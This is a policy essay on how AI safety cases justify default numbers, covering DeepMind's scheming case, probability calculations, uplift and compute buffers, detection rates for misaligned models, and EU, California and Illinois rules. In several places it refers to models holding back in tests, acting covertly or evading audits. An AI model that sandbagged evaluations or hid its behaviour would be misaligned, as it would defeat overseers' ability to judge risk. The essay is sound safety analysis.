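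The reviewers' most damaging criticism was of a premise in DeepMind's safety case, that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, rather than of the tests. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. If ordinary mistakes can get past human oversight and do this much damage, a model may not need to be good at hiding to cause severe harm, and its failure in tests of hiding is less reassuring. The safety case was about scheming, and accidents are arguably a separate risk, but these two still count directly against its premise.

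### Putting a probability on the whole case

A decision-maker may want one figure for how likely the whole argument is to be right. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe how analysts can carry probabilities from the evidence up through the steps of an argument. How the sub-claims combine depends on whether the argument needs all of them or only one. An argument like DeepMind's has both kinds of step. Suppose analysts are 90% sure of the theory that severe harm requires both abilities, and 80% sure, for each ability, that the model lacks it. If all these doubts are independent, the argument holds with a probability of

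0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 86%

The two claims about the model's abilities back each other up, as two pumps do in a nuclear plant. Like the pumps, they can fail together, since both could be wrong if the model held back in the tests.

| How the doubts are related | Chance that the argument holds |
|---|---|
| All independent | 86% |
| Holding back accounts for half of the doubt about each ability | 80% |
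| Unknown | Between 70% and 90% |

The lower limit is 70%, which is 100% minus the 10% doubt about the theory and the full 20% doubt about the abilities. This calculation doesn't assume that the two doubts are independent, so an analyst who wants a conservative figure should use it. The upper limit is 90% because the argument can't be more certain than a theory it depends on.

Even invented inputs can help a developer decide what to examine next. If the doubts are independent, becoming 99% sure of the theory would raise the total from 86% to 95%, while becoming 90% sure that the model can't act unnoticed would raise it only to 88%. So a developer with limited time should examine the theory, which the CrowdStrike example calls into question, before building more tests. This priority would stay the same for a fairly wide range of inputs, so it is more reliable than the 86% figure.

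A case with more steps is even more sensitive to dependence between them. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that if its first claim is wrong and its models can act covertly, many of its other claims also fail. Multiplying separate probabilities for those claims would be misleading, because several of them largely rest on the same assumption.

People also tend to misread the total. If it is 86%, the remaining 14% is the chance that the safety argument fails, not the chance of catastrophe, since a model can be safe even if the argument is bad. To compare the 14% with a risk threshold such as 0.1%, an analyst would also have to estimate how likely severe harm is if the argument fails, and there is no data for that estimate either.

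Stephen Barrett, who led the DeepMind review, had already tried to produce such figures. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), he, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model was unable to help with cyberattacks, using language models in place of an expert panel. They found it hard to quantify their confidence but thought that trying could improve the safety case. In the DeepMind review, Barrett's team did not estimate overall confidence. They thought such an estimate was most useful once an argument was logically sound and its authors had dealt with the known objections, and this one had not reached that point.

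Their order of work seems right, because anyone who assigns a probability to an argument with a missing step has silently filled the gap and is judging a different argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also reject that one figure can capture confidence. They want analysts to record objections and remaining doubts alongside the positive case. The best reason to publish a number anyway is that it exposes disagreement, which is the reason Murray and colleagues gave for their misuse estimates. For example, two executives can both accept "moderately confident" when one means 60% and the other 90%.

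In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and other colleagues ask whoever approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it, and to write down what they don't understand. They also require the safety case to identify its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. A single detection rate for every kind of misalignment is one such simplification, and the audit that missed the model with the memory file suggests that it isn't true enough. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether their questions reveal how well a real decision-maker understands a case.

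## When a default number is justified

People who approve AI safety cases usually can't wait for someone to measure the detection rate for every kind of misalignment, so they have to decide whether to accept a number with weak or no support. The eight kinds of default below have been tested to very different degrees, and only toxicologists have full written rules for replacing their defaults.

| Number | Source | Test | Result | Rule for replacing it |
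|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear error factors of 3 to 10 | Factory-worker data, widened by two specialists | Outside reviews, simulator studies, operator examinations | Reviewers thought the 1975 study's ranges too narrow | None in the handbook, though analysts now revise equipment failure rates with plant data |
| Toxicologists' factor of 100 | A 1954 proposal with little data | Comparisons across many chemicals | Too small for about 15% of chemicals, judging by rat data | Written, for each part of the factor |
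| Sixfold compute buffer | Anthropic's 2023 policy, with no published data | Published test scores converted into compute | Gains from under 2 to over 20, depending on the test | None, and Anthropic dropped the buffer |
| Allowance for capability that a test misses | Testers' judgement | Models with deliberately hidden abilities | Fine-tuning often recovers them, but future methods remain unknown | None beyond testing again |
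| Uplift limits of 2.8 and 5 for biological weapons | Anthropic's unpublished threat analysis | Trials with and without a model | Uplifts from 0.79 to 4.16, depending on the task | None, and Anthropic now defines its thresholds in words |
| Speed-up of AI research | Staff estimates | Randomized trials, METR's investigation at Anthropic | Programmers overestimated their speed 1.5-fold, and Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before | None |
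| Inputs to misuse models | Small expert panels | Calibration exercises, comparison with a language model | No check against real outcomes yet | None, though SaferAI plans to register predictions |
| Chance of detecting a misaligned model | Anthropic's "moderately confident" | Audits of deliberately misaligned models | Three successes in four, so anywhere from 19% to 99% | None |

Anthropic replaced its buffer and its uplift limits with qualitative wording rather than better numbers. European toxicologists, by contrast, can replace one part of their default with a measurement and keep the rest.

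### How untested numbers become customary

Repetition makes a number look better supported than it is. If ten documents copy one guess, a reader who doesn't trace the citations will see ten sources that agree. The nuclear handbook kept a 10% miss rate for checkers because no data had been found to change it, and the next analyst could cite the handbook. Two documents that probably drew on the same survey of AI enhancements gave figures as far apart as 20 and 1,000.

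People also need a common figure so that they can compare results. European toxicologists can't change the factor of 100 alone because regulators elsewhere use it too. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines a standard outside attacker on a company's computers. This attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Real attackers may be quite different, but two companies that use the definition mean the same thing when they claim to be secure against outsiders.

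Testing is expensive, and the organisation that pays for it may not benefit. Detecting an uplift of 1.4 in laboratory work could take about 1,600 people in each group. If a developer ran and published such a trial, its competitors could use the result for free. The result might also be worse than the default. For the same reason, a chemical company that expects bad results does better by not testing.

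Laws and company policies make round numbers harder to change. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. A threshold like this determines who has legal duties, so it can be badly placed, but it can't be false as an uplift of 3 can. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter warned that 10²⁵ might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

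California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including its threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour a simple number over a more accurate one that only the developer can calculate. Simplicity is a sensible priority for a legal threshold, but it is a poor reason to keep a simple uplift estimate in a safety case.

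### Whether development should wait for justification

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the strictest position. *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers publish every assumption behind their tests, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. Regulators could then stop development if the tests show that a system is probably dangerous, or if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions.

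Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions about existing models: that testers have considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that testers have brought out its full ability. They list seven more for predicting what future models will do. One is that the gap in compute between early warning signs and the danger itself will be large enough. They say that nobody can predict the size of this gap or even show that it exists, so Anthropic's sixfold buffer would not have met their standard.

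Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about justifying assumptions about misuse than assumptions about models acting on their own. For misuse, testers need to find whatever human attackers could find, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. A model acting alone might use a method that no human would think of, so testers would have to get close to the true limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart don't know how anyone could show that testers had done this.

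For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability", but give no figure. The figure matters because there are ten assumptions. If each has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 90% chance that all ten hold, each needs about a 99% chance. If the assumptions tend to fail together, 95% for each can give a combined chance above 60%, and it can't give one below 50% however the failures are related.

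The proposal creates the right incentive, because developers could no longer gain from leaving an awkward number unmeasured. But if nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, the rule would stop all high-risk development, however careful the developer. That may be the right policy. The case for it would depend on how dangerous advanced AI is and what would be lost by halting development, and comparing the evidence for different defaults would add little.

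Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to follow established safety engineering, which doesn't demand a justification for every remaining doubt. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity and record what they did. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the standard for that decision is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of further work would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

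Their paper is about safety cases as a whole, but the same practices would help with defaults. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions each one requires. A developer could keep a similar log of its defaults, with an owner and a review date for each number. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because each argument has to fit its own system. Copying a default from last year's safety case into this year's would be a small example of what they warn against.

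Methods from older industries may not transfer well, however, and the same researchers expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. They also point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. They think the British standard eases this problem, but the risk owner still has to put a finite value on the harm to use the standard to decide when to stop adding precautions, because no precaution costs grossly more than an infinite benefit.

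Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because he thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The researchers reply that engineers build a proper safety case by gathering evidence throughout development. His worry about reasoning applies especially to defaults, because an author who needs a certain conclusion can find a respectable source for whichever uplift supports it, whether 0.79, 1.42, 2.53 or 4.16.

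Defenders of provisional defaults argue that if nobody writes a number down, the decision still gets made, but on an unstated guess. For example, a developer that leaves uplift out of a calculation has in effect set it to 1. Lawmakers have a similar problem, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench ineffective policies, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later policies can use.

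Much of this disagreement depends on whether development would really stop. If a company will release its model anyway, a stated default is better than a hidden one because outsiders can challenge it. But if a regulator can make the company wait, accepting the default may remove the main reason to measure anything. Defenders of defaults are right about most decisions today, since few regulators can order a halt. However, their argument supports stating the number, not necessarily accepting the conclusion drawn from it.

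### Conditions for accepting a default

Five conditions would help a reviewer decide how much to rely on a default. Most existing defaults fail at least one.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can trace the number to its source | The parts of the toxicologists' 100 | The uplift limit of 2.8 |
| Any error probably overstates the risk | Treating a strong model as having reached the lower biological threshold, CB-1 | Assuming that audits catch most misaligned models |
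| The conclusion survives plausible changes to the number | A staff speed-up of 1.3, against a twofold limit on company progress | An uplift of 3, when 5 would break the limit |
| A written rule says what evidence replaces the number | The European rules for chemicals | The 10% miss rate for checkers |
| A test would cost more than its result could be worth | Checking very rare operator errors in a simulator | Rewriting prompts and tools before concluding that a model is weak |

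The most useful condition for justifying a default number is that plausible changes to it would not change the conclusion. If a model would pass with any uplift from 1 to 20, it hardly matters whether the developer assumed 3 or 6. But it is hard to decide which changes are plausible without knowing where the number came from. Reviewers should consider a different range for an uplift of 3 from a trial with 300 people than for an uplift of 3 agreed on in a meeting. They should therefore ask about the source first, even though a good source is not enough if a small change to the number would reverse the conclusion.

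The cost of testing can justify leaving a number unmeasured, but unlike the other conditions, it provides no evidence that the number is right. An estimate that an operator fails once in 10,000 attempts, for example, is expensive to check and may still be wrong by a factor of ten. If the decision depends on such an estimate, the developer can add another safeguard, restrict access or delay release.

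The toxicologists' factor of 100 would have failed these conditions when the UN's committee adopted it in 1957, because nobody had shown that it overstated the risk and there was no rule for replacing it. Yet it was probably better than letting each manufacturer choose its own factor, and later tests showed that it covered most chemicals. So the conditions are too strict for deciding whether anyone may use a number at all, but they work better for deciding whether a safety case may rest on it. A number that fails them can still be used until a set date, by which somebody must test it or defend it again.

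Written rules for replacing a default need to let evidence raise it as well as lower it. A rule that accepts any evidence for a lower uplift but demands a large trial for a higher one would slowly push the number down, whatever the true uplift. The US National Research Council required clearly superior evidence before departing from a default, which prevents casual changes but also keeps a bad default in place when the evidence against it is only moderately good. A lower standard makes more sense for an AI default with hardly any support. One careful trial should be enough to replace a figure agreed in a meeting, particularly if the trial suggests more danger.

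### When a cautious number makes a model look safer

A high estimate isn't conservative if the analyst subtracts it, as in the safety case for misuse safeguards. Developers often ask how much risk a new model adds to the risk from models people can already use, so they subtract the existing risk from the total. If the new model would bring the total to 0.5% a year and the limit on added risk is 0.2%, the model is within the limit only if the existing risk is at least 0.3%. Overestimating the existing risk can therefore make a model appear to meet the limit when it doesn't.

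| Estimated risk from existing models | Total with the new model | Added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | Fails |
| 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | Passes |

If the true risk from existing models is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.4% is cautious for judging whether those models are too dangerous, but it makes the new model look four times safer than it is. A safety case may therefore need a high estimate of this risk for judging the existing models and a low one for judging what the new model adds.

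Even a correct comparison can allow the total risk to grow. If five models in a row each add 0.15%, each passes the 0.2% limit, but together they add 0.75%. Each release also raises the starting point for the next comparison. A safety case therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as on added risk.

The EU's code lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Minor gains in ability don't count if they add no material risk. The comparison must include a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. If the older model no longer qualifies as a reference, the signatory has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped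 because of the comparison.

A reference model normally needs a full risk assessment, which helps to stop small increases in risk from accumulating unnoticed. But a model can also qualify if it was on the market before the code came out, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. For those older models, the code makes a default assumption by accepting a record of no known problems in place of a full assessment.

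California's law doesn't count the risk from information that a model provides if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of broadly trained, general-purpose model that the law regulates). A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk from dangerous instructions just because a competitor's model gives them too.

### What a test is worth

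Suppose a developer will accept a yearly risk of up to 0.5%. It assumes a baseline of 0.1%, leaves out safeguards to simplify the calculation, and uses a default uplift with a median of 3 and an error factor of 3. The median risk is then 0.3% and the mean is about 0.38%, both within the limit, but the 95th percentile is 0.9%, which is above it. The result again depends on which figure the developer's policy limits.

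The limit corresponds to an uplift of 5. With an error factor of 3, the standard deviation of the uplift's logarithm is 0.67, so the chance that the true uplift exceeds 5 is

1 − Φ(ln(5 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.67) ≈ 22%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Now suppose the developer runs a trial that leaves the median at 3 and cuts the error factor to 1.5. The chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 2%.

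| What the developer is unsure about | Mean yearly risk | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default uplift, error factor 3 | 0.38% | 0.9% | 22% |
| Uplift after the trial, error factor 1.5 | 0.31% | 0.45% | 2% |
| The same, and whether the trial resembles a real attack (error factor 2) | 0.34% | 0.67% | 15% |
| The same, and the baseline (error factor 3) | 0.42% | 1.2% | 27% |

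The last two rows, which assume that the doubts are independent, show how easily a developer could be too reassured by the 2%. A trial measures uplift on a stand-in task, and a modest doubt about whether the result carries over to real attacks brings the chance of exceeding the limit back up to 15%. If the baseline is also a guess, the chance is 27%, higher than the developer first calculated. Without the trial it would be about 31% under the same assumptions, so the trial would have changed little. The developer might then do better to spend its money on measuring the baseline, if anyone can find a way to do it.

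A trial this precise would need about 22 successes without the model and 66 with it, if the precision came only from counting successes. In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. At that rate, the developer would need about 330 people in each group, more than four times as many as the 2025 trial had.

The trial could also move the median away from 3. If the default's range is right, there is about a one-in-five chance that the new median will be above 5, and the developer will learn that its model probably exceeds the limit. Averaged over all the trial's possible results, the chance that the model exceeds the limit is still 22%, because the trial measures the model without changing it. The trial is valuable because the developer can respond differently to different results.

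That value can be put in money, again with invented figures. Releasing the model is worth $40 million, and if its uplift is above 5, the release also causes $100 million of harm. Without a trial, release has an expected value of

$40 million − 22% × $100 million = $18 million

so the developer releases the model. A perfect trial would stop the release in the 22% of cases where it does a net $60 million of damage, which makes the trial worth about $13 million. The trial with an error factor of 1.5 would sometimes lead to the wrong decision and is worth about $9 million. The developer should run it if it costs $5 million and accept the default if it costs $20 million.

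If the limit were 5% instead of 0.5%, the uplift would have to exceed 50 to breach the limit. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is about 1 in 80,000, so a trial would be nearly worthless unless the harm were enormous. The default would be good enough for that decision even though the evidence for it would be no better.

The calculation changes if other people suffer most of the harm. A developer that would bear only $30 million of the $100 million would still profit from releasing the dangerous version, so no result would change its decision and the trial would be worth nothing to it. For everyone together, a perfect trial would still be worth $13 million. A developer's view that a test isn't worth the cost is therefore weak evidence that the default should stand, and someone who doesn't profit from the release should have a say.

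### What the law and the EU code require

The EU's code has the most detailed requirements. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin when they apply them. The margin must account for possible improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment itself, and safeguards that people might get around. The code's examples of weaknesses include poor elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A company would need a record of its earlier estimates to know how accurate they were, and few of the eight defaults have one.

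The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or whether to compare the limit with a median, a mean or a 95th percentile. Companies may also express the risk in words, such as "moderate". But they must report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, explain why the risk is acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The last requirement is close to a rule for replacing a default. The developer in the example could write that its case fails if a trial finds an uplift above 5.

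Signatories also have to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. Their testers must be as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the relevant attackers, and outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. If a signatory searches early and can't find qualified evaluators, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

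California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, how they assess models against those thresholds and how they use outside assessors. The section that sets out these duties doesn't mention safety margins or uncertainty. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it would probably have to justify dropping a numerical buffer from the framework. A default that appears only in the assessment of one model gets less scrutiny, because the company has to publish only a summary of the assessment and may remove trade secrets.

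The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This could cover a company that calls a number conservative without any basis, but the claim would be hard to prove false when nobody knows the true value.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following California's and New York's, with a few additions. The main addition is an independent audit, which no state had required before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must report how far the developer complied and make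 recommendations.

A compliance audit is narrower than the expert review that Barnett and Thiergart proposed. An auditor could confirm that a developer applied an uplift limit of 2.8 exactly as it promised in its framework, but never ask where the 2.8 came from.
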